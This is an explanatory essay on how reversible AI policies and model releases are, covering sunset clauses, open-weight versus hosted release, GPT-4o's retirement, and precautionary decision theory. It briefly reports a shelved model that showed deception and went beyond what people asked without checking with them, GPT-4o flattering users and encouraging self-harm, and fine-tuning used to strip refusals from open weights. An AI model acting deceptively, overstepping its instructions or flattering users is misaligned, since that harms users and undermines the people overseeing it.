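Bills in Congress would override state AI laws to different degrees. A Senate draft would replace those laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep more protective laws. A floor leaves more options open,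 because states could keep testing stricter rules. If the federal rules were also a ceiling and turned out to be too weak, only Congress could correct them.

### Laws with an end date

One way to limit lock-in is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years. States could then have legislated again, but companies would by then have built products and trained staff under the federal rules alone. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), making them harder for a later president to abolish.

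The draft would also have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The act protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, and its history shows what can go wrong with a sunset. Its ten-year limit arrived at the end of September 2025, when Congress was deadlocked over spending. Although members of both parties supported the act, the protections lapsed until a spending bill revived them in November.

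Whether a sunset is worth this risk depends on whether losing a needed law does more harm than keeping an unneeded one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a law will still be needed in five years. With a sunset, legislators would let a needed law lapse 20% of the time and renew an unneeded one 30% of the time. Without one, they would always keep a needed law but fail to repeal an unneeded one 80% of the time.

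| | Chance of losing a needed law | Chance of keeping an unneeded law |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | 14% | 9% |
| No sunset | 0% | 24% |

The sunset leads to slightly fewer mistakes, 23% compared with 24% without it. But if losing a needed law does five times as much harm as keeping an unneeded one, the expected harm is 0.79 units with the sunset and 0.24 without it. On these figures, a sunset is worthwhile only if losing a needed law is at most about 7% more harmful than keeping an unneeded one. That might be true of a rule about paperwork, but probably not of a rule that keeps dangerous models off the market.

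A review clause avoids accidental lapses because the rule stays in force during the review. SB 53, for example, requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. If Freitas-Groff is right that policies persist because people stop thinking about them, a review could help by bringing the rule back to legislators' attention. But legislators can ignore a report, so a clause that also required them to vote would help more. Neither would help much if the main obstacle were instead money that companies had already spent.

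Legislators can also let a regulator adjust a number without a new law. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change this threshold unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. This is useful because developers keep getting more from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold eventually misses models it should cover. But the Commission could also raise the threshold under pressure from companies, and few voters would notice. The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object, so a deadlock would not end it the way it ended the American cybersecurity protections.

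## Can the release of an AI model be taken back?

If the European Commission sets the AI Act's computing threshold too high, it can lower the threshold later. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't correct a mistake in the same way, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the model. Developers can, however, end other kinds of release.

### Four kinds of release

A developer may use a new model only inside the company, for example to write code. It may also give access to selected partners, such as security firms. In a hosted release, the public uses the model through the company's servers, either in an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can copy and run the model.

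*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the moment the weights become public. Until then, the only copies are on computers the developer controls or rents, unless someone steals them.

| Kind of release | What the developer can withdraw | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff access, and the weights too if the company deletes them | Methods the researchers learned and code the model wrote |
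| Selected partners | The partners' access | What the partners found out and any repairs they made |
| Hosted release | Everyone's access | Users' habits, products built on the model and its past outputs |
| Open-weight release | The official download page and technical support | Copies, modified versions and everything a hosted release leaves behind |

After any of these releases, nobody can withdraw the knowledge that such a model is possible. Rivals who hear what the model can do know that a similar one is worth trying to build. Methods spread too. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), improvements in closed systems often inform open research, and companies with closed models frequently adopt techniques developed for open ones.

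### A model that never reached the public

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked for without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

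OpenAI's decision not to release the model was easy to reverse. The company could still release the model later if it kept the weights, and the public had not lost a product it relied on.

Shelving a model doesn't prevent harm inside the company, or harm that spreads from there. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, and used the time to improve isolation and network controls. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Using a model internally is therefore a separate decision from releasing it, and one the company may need to reverse even if no customer ever sees the model.

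### Nine weeks with selected partners

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could be used for cyberattacks if it was released before software makers could test their defences. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

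Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, while a version called Mythos 5 lifts some of these safeguards for trusted partners. Anthropic can tighten the safeguards later because the requests go through servers it controls.

If Anthropic had ended the partners' access to the model in May, the partners would still have known about the flaws they had found. That knowledge is dangerous while a flaw is unrepaired, but much less so once the software's makers have repaired it and users have installed the repair. The repair also stays in place after the partners lose access.

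Anthropic could instead have opened Mythos Preview to everyone in April and cut off access a week later if people misused it. But it could not have undone any attacks people carried out that week. Being able to withdraw a model quickly therefore gives little protection against harm that happens fast and lasts.

Some partner stages are much shorter. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and gave it first to a limited set of organisations, with the public due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to notice an obvious fault, but not to repair much of the world's software. However, OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

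### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model it had released in May 2024. The update made the model flatter its users too much, and outside evaluators found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses this as an example of a release that a developer could reverse. Going back stopped the update from giving more bad advice, but it couldn't undo anything people had already done on that advice.

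On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many users protested. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and soon offered GPT-4o again as an optional older model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed an attachment to it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what kinds of loss people felt but not how many users felt them.

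OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Most people had apparently lost the habit of using GPT-4o in the six months since GPT-5 appeared, though the figure may also be low because users had to select the older model themselves.

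The model also didn't disappear everywhere at once. OpenAI didn't change the API when it made the announcement, so other companies' products could keep using GPT-4o. But Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API on 17 February. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. Anyone who moved to the API to keep their old assistant got an earlier model with the same name.

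The dates were different for business customers. A page on Microsoft's help site warned that two versions of GPT-4o would stop working on its cloud service on 31 March 2026, and that any product tied to one of them would break that day. A product's makers could switch it to another model, but they would have to check that it still worked.

GPT-4o shows that a company can stop a hosted model within a day and restart it almost as fast. Users can't do either, and stopping a model doesn't undo the effects it has already had. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for the people who used it.

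OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o failed because paying customers objected, although the company was technically able to carry it out. That did not matter much if the main complaint was about GPT-5's tone, but customers might object just as strongly to losing a dangerous model. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. If that is right, a popular model can become harder to withdraw the longer people use it, even though switching it off remains just as simple.

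### Can a retired model come back?

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in August 2025 because it still had the weights. If a company deletes a model's weights, it has to train the model again to bring it back, and the new one will probably behave differently.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says this avoids "irreversibly closing any doors". It also says the company retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number.

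Keeping a model's weights is cheap compared with running the model for the public, which requires many expensive chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Whether retiring a model is reversible depends on who wants it back. Anthropic can load the saved weights whenever it is willing to pay for the chips, but users depend on the company's decision. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models public again "at some point", and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. A researcher with a two-year grant may not be able to wait. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed the promise to preserve weights but thought much remained to be done to preserve some form of access.

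Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first of its models to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The process includes interviewing the model about its preferences because Anthropic thinks models might have morally relevant ones, though it calls this its most speculative reason for caution. If the idea turned out to be true, only a company that had kept the model's weights could still act on it.

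Keeping the weights is also risky, because thieves might copy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A company that has shelved a dangerous model must therefore either delete it, which is irreversible, or store it and risk a leak, which is also irreversible.

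### Why nobody can recall open weights

A downloaded model is a set of files that work without the developer's servers, so the developer cannot turn off other people's copies and usually has no record of who holds them. When OpenAI delayed its first open-weight models since 2019, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

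OpenAI published the larger of these models, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Casper and colleagues contrast it with GPT-4o, noting that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. If there were 3 million copies and people deleted 99.99% of them, the remaining 300 would be enough to replace those deleted.

Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but not for determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

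Safeguards don't last reliably either. Users can switch off filters that run alongside a model, and can often remove its trained refusals with a little fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Most people lack the skill to do this to a very large model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

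The most durable protection is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and users can't recover it simply by removing a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences that developers added after training. Tse and colleagues warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it later.

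People can also limit the harm from a bad release without recalling it. For example, they can repair vulnerable software or make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. These measures may leave the copies much less able to do damage, though they don't bring back the world as it was before the release.

### China's exemption for public technology

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) says the controls could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt AI technology that has already entered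 the public domain through open source or published papers.

The exemption makes sense if nobody can recall what is already public. A ban on exporting weights that foreigners have already copied would burden Chinese companies while people abroad kept their copies. The government can still control the next model if it acts before the developer publishes it.

The draft also covers running restricted models overseas but leaves out access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company that serves foreign customers from its own computers can later stop serving them, so API access is easier to end than a transfer of the model itself.

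### What openness keeps available

Users can benefit when nobody can recall a model. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, it could still have removed the model from ChatGPT, but people who relied on it could have run their own copies or paid another firm to do so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users instead tried to build substitutes before the final retirement.

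Researchers also benefit, because they can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and some studies of how models work require direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues, who stress the risks of open release, acknowledge that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Smaller and poorer countries may have the most to gain from open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people in low-resource regions could miss out on AI's benefits without open weights. Developers can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language that a large company might ignore. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records abroad, and a foreign supplier can't cut off the service.

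These benefits shrink as models grow. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs two terabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, much more than a single AI chip has. Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of running such models confines some kinds of misuse to well-resourced groups. Because of the same cost, a small university may have to rent computers from a large foreign company, which brings back some of the dependence that openness was supposed to remove.

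Withholding a model also affects who holds power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises the risks of open weights but warns that keeping some models closed might concentrate large amounts of power. The first organisations to get Mythos Preview included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which had nine weeks to use it before the public got a similar model. The Linux Foundation, which supports software that anyone can use for free, was also a partner, so some of the benefit probably reached people without access.

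Tse and colleagues call it a defining feature of open-weight releases that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Keeping a model closed therefore leaves the developer more options, but as with the yew and the wider road, acting later may not be as good as acting now. In two years, customers may have built their businesses around the company's servers, and smaller competitors may have closed, and publishing an old model would not bring them back.

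### When is it safe enough to publish?

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release models in tiers, with more openness for models that have proved safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly suggests that openness may be worth the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

Many people judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If several similar models are already public, withholding another protects almost nobody. But small additions can build up. Ten releases that each raised the risk of some kind of attack by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

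Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open-weight release increases this risk more than closed release does. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, also publishes open-weight models. If such evidence appeared later, developers could change how they released their next models but could not recall the ones already public.

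A developer can learn more by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Suppose publishing a model now would do 10 units of good over the next six months, but there is a 5% chance that it has a fault that would later do 300 units of harm. If a six-month hosted trial would be certain to reveal the fault, waiting would avoid an expected 15 units of harm, which justifies the delay. If the trial would have only a 50% chance of revealing it, waiting would avoid 7.5 units, and a developer that meant to publish anyway should publish now.

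A hosted trial can miss many dangers because users can't alter the model as freely as they could with the weights. Developers can look for these dangers by trying to make the model harmful themselves. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But other people may find better ways to alter the models, and copies will still be available when they do.

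## How can pauses, rules and releases be compared?

Any ranking of pauses, rules and releases by reversibility depends on choices that people often leave unstated, such as who would have to undo the action and how soon. This is true even though a legislature can repeal a law and nobody can recall open weights. A comparison that others can check needs seven entries for each option.

### The seven entries

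1. What has to return before the step counts as undone.
2. The baseline.
3. Who would have to undo it.
4. The time limit.
5. The reversal cost.
6. The chance that reversal will be possible within that time.
7. The chance that those able to reverse the step will do so.

People should settle the first four entries, which are choices, before they estimate the last three.

The table applies the procedure to four options. In every column, the conditions to be restored concern which frontier models exist and who may build and run them. E marks an estimate based mainly on evidence from real cases, and J marks a judgement.

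| | Six-month pause with an end date | Licensing law with a review clause | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has to return | The models companies would have trained | Training without a licence, and any models the regulator refused | No outside access to the model | No outside access to the model |
| Baseline | Training continues | No licence needed | The model stays inside the company | The model stays inside the company |
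| Who would undo it | Governments let it lapse and companies catch up | The legislature repeals it and refused companies train their models | The developer | Everyone with a copy |
| Time limit | One year | One year | One year | One year |
| Reversal cost | High: six months of training to make up (J) | Medium: a new law, and training for refused models (J) | Low: OpenAI could remove GPT-4o within a day (E) | No budget is large enough (E) |
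| Chance that it is possible | Medium: stored-up chips would help (J) | Medium: the EU amended its AI Act in eight months (E) | High: the developer controls access (E) | Almost none: copies are out of reach (E) |
| Chance that they will do it | High: it lapses unless governments renew it (J) | Low: most policies that narrowly passed US referendums lasted (E) | Medium: customers' protests brought GPT-4o back (E) | Low: some people will want to keep their copies (J) |

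An estimate marked E isn't necessarily reliable. GPT-4o is only one model, the referendums weren't about AI, and a review clause might make repeal more likely than the referendum results suggest.

### How far the table ranks them

One option beats another outright if it is at least as reversible on all three estimates and more reversible on at least one. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British manual for public bodies, calls this dominance and says that one option is unlikely to dominate all the others.

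Here, every other option ranks above open-weight release, and hosted release also ranks above the licensing law. The pause remains unranked against the law and hosted release because it takes more to reverse than either, but people are more likely to actually reverse it.

Few people have to choose between a law and a hosted release. The table ranks the options for a developer deciding whether to host a model or publish its weights, but not for a government deciding between a pause and a licensing law.

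When one option beats another outright, the manual recommends asking whether the weaker option has an advantage the criteria left out. Open-weight release has one, because a hospital with its own copy of a model can't lose access to it. That may be a good reason to publish the weights, but it doesn't make the release easier to undo.

People could rank the remaining pairs by giving each row a weight and adding up the scores. The manual allows this only if the value of a good score on one row doesn't depend on the scores on the others. The last two rows fail that condition. If an option could earn 10 points for reversal being possible and 10 for people being willing, a developer eager to recall its open-weight model would earn 10 points for a recall that can't happen. Multiplying the chance that reversal is possible by the chance that people are willing would give that recall a score of zero.

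Leaving two options unranked does not mean that they are equally reversible. They may be unranked only because information is missing, such as how quickly companies could catch up after a pause.

### An order that flips

These invented figures illustrate how the order can change. A government is choosing between a six-month pause and a licensing law, and either counts as reversed once a company is again free to train a large model. There is a 20% chance that the government will renew the pause for another year. Under the law, an applicant has a 20% chance of getting a licence within three months and a 90% chance within a year. A large company can certainly afford to apply, but a start-up has only a 20% chance of raising the money to apply.

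| Chance that the company is free to train | Pause | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, after three months | 0% | 20% |
| Large company, after a year | 80% | 90% |
| Start-up, after three months | 0% | 4% |
| Start-up, after a year | 80% | 18% |

A licence gives the company back what it lost, even though the law stays in force. Over a year, the law is more reversible than the pause for the large company but much less reversible for the start-up. Over three months, however, the law is slightly more reversible for the start-up.

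The government could give the large company a weight of w and the start-up a weight of 1 − w. Over a year, the law scores 90w + 18(1 − w), which is more than the pause's 80 only if w is above about 0.86. If officials can't agree on a weight, they can still check whether any weight they would seriously defend changes which option scores higher.

### Peterson's impossibility result

Under a stricter rule, we would always choose the option less likely to cause irreparable harm. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary rules of this kind conflict with other reasonable principles of choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out the four conditions of Peterson's more powerful theorem.

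1. Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, we should prefer the other act, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
2. Trade-offs: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, we should not prefer the other.
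4. Total order: we can rank any two acts, and if we prefer A to B and B to C, we prefer A to C.

Peterson proved that nobody can consistently accept all four. In his theorem, "fatal" only marks a cut-off, and Boyer-Kassem notes that fatal outcomes are typically irreversible. Suppose a developer has two plans for releasing a model.

| | Irreparable harm | Large benefit | Small benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
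| Plan X | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Plan Y | 2% | 60% | 38% |

If a difference of one percentage point is enough, precaution requires the developer to prefer X. But the trade-off condition implies that in some pair like this one, Y's better prospects exactly make up for its extra risk, so the plans are equally good and X can't be better.

Boyer-Kassem thinks the trade-off condition begs the question, since the point of precaution is that ordinary benefits can't make up for a catastrophe. He also objects that Peterson's precaution condition counts only each act's most likely fatal outcome. Suppose one repair to a leaking nuclear plant would kill the repair team in one situation, which has a 10% chance of arising. Another would kill them in any of five situations, each with a 4% chance. The condition favours the second repair, although it is twice as likely to kill them. Stefánsson (2018), in *On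 the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, replies that situations with the same outcomes should count as one, and that the condition is meant for cases with only one possible fatal outcome per act.

### Stewart's extension

Defenders of precaution also replied that Peterson's theorem assumes too much. They care most about deep uncertainty, where people may be unable to say which of two events is more likely, and incommensurable values, where neither of two outcomes is better and they aren't equally good either. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, uses just two conditions to extend the result to these cases, asking only which options are acceptable to choose. An option can be acceptable without being at least as good as the alternative.

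1. Precaution: suppose X and Y each have one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is more worth choosing than the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely. If Y is sufficiently more likely to lead to its catastrophe, Y is not acceptable when X is available.
2. Trade-offs: there is at least one pair, X and Y, with the same possible outcomes, none negligibly unlikely and only one catastrophic, where Y is sufficiently more likely to lead to the catastrophe but is still acceptable.

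The first condition forbids every choice of this kind and the second permits at least one, so they contradict each other and the proof is almost immediate. Anyone who rejects all such trade-offs can accept the theorem and keep the strict rule. But a developer who would accept plan Y even once has given up that rule, however uncertain they are about everything else.

Stewart also generalizes Peterson's other theorem, which concerns a rule based only on the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose policy A has a 2% chance of wiping out one species of fish and a 1% chance of wiping out every fish in the sea, while policy B has a 1% chance of the smaller loss and a 2% chance of the larger. Both have a 3% chance of irreparable harm, so the rule permits either. But if making a worse outcome less likely always improves a policy, only A is acceptable.

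Stewart's result applies to a strict priority for reversibility if that priority requires people to choose the option less likely to cause irreparable harm, regardless of the other option's benefits. The result doesn't apply to the reversibility rule, because that rule covers only cases where other things are equal, and plans X and Y offer very different benefits.

Someone who wants to keep the strict priority could refuse every trade-off. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to discuss seriously, and points out that most people endorsed AI research despite warnings of catastrophe because it promised benefits such as fewer traffic deaths. The result also doesn't apply to people in complete ignorance, who can't compare any likelihoods, but they can't use the strict rule to choose the option less likely to cause irreparable harm.

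### Tie-breaker, cost or veto

People who agree on every entry in the table may still disagree about how much reversibility should count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer can publish a model's weights, host the model, or give access only to selected partners, and that each option has a 20% chance of turning out to be a mistake. If a hosted or partner release is a mistake, the loss is whatever it takes to withdraw the model, while for an open-weight release it is the harm people have to live with.

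| | Value before counting mistakes | Cost of a mistake | Value after subtracting 20% of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | 100 | 60 | 88 |
| Hosted release | 95 | 10 | 93 |
| Selected partners | 80 | 1 | 79.8 |

If reversibility only breaks ties, the developer publishes the weights, because that option alone has the highest value, 100. If the loss from a mistake counts like any other loss, hosting is best. If the developer rules out any release where mistakes would lose more than 5 units, only the partner release is left.

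The tie-breaker does badly here because it leaves out a downside that the developer can estimate. It is more useful when the values are in doubt. Stewart describes a rule that first keeps every option that is best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses precaution to choose among them. Suppose open-weight release is worth 70 on one estimate and 130 on another, while on both estimates hosting is worth 95 and the partner release 80. The partner release is never best, so the rule drops it. Open-weight release and hosting remain, and if reversibility decides between them, the developer hosts the model.

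The wider the range of reasonable estimates, the more options pass the first step. For someone clueless about the long run, nearly every option may be best on some estimate, so a rule meant only to break ties could determine almost every choice.

The 2026 essay *Reversibility* mixes three ways of weighing reversibility. It uses reversibility to break ties between good actions, subtracts a penalty for irreversibility from expected value, and treats an infinite penalty as a veto.

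A veto needs a threshold, and Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that no threshold works well. Suppose a government will risk a certain number of patients needing intensive care if the economic gain is large enough, but no gain would persuade it to risk one more. A single patient then makes an enormous difference to what the government may do.

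The government could make the limit vague, so that one more patient never makes much difference. It might then repeatedly accept one more patient in return for more money, until it reached a total that no amount of money could justify. It would then prefer the policy it started with, so its preferences would be circular. If it instead refused to choose whenever the limit was unclear, it could end up with no permissible option.

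A veto on any added chance of extinction is just as demanding. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started up the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics warned that it might create a black hole that would end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, but Stefánsson thinks nobody could justifiably have been 100% certain. Under the veto, CERN should have abandoned the experiment, however useful it was. Ignoring very small risks would avoid that result, but officials would need a limit for what counts as very small, which brings back the same problem.

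Stefánsson accepts that a veto may work better in practice than a calculation that depends on unknown numbers. Governments already use vetoes to draw up shortlists. Under the UK Government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, analysts rate possible parts of a plan red, amber or green against the factors it needs to succeed, and drop anything rated red. They then compare the shortlisted plans by their costs and benefits or their cost-effectiveness. A government could give a red rating to anything that might do irreparable harm on a large scale, and treat reversal as an ordinary cost for everything else. The government would still sometimes drop one option and keep another almost as dangerous.
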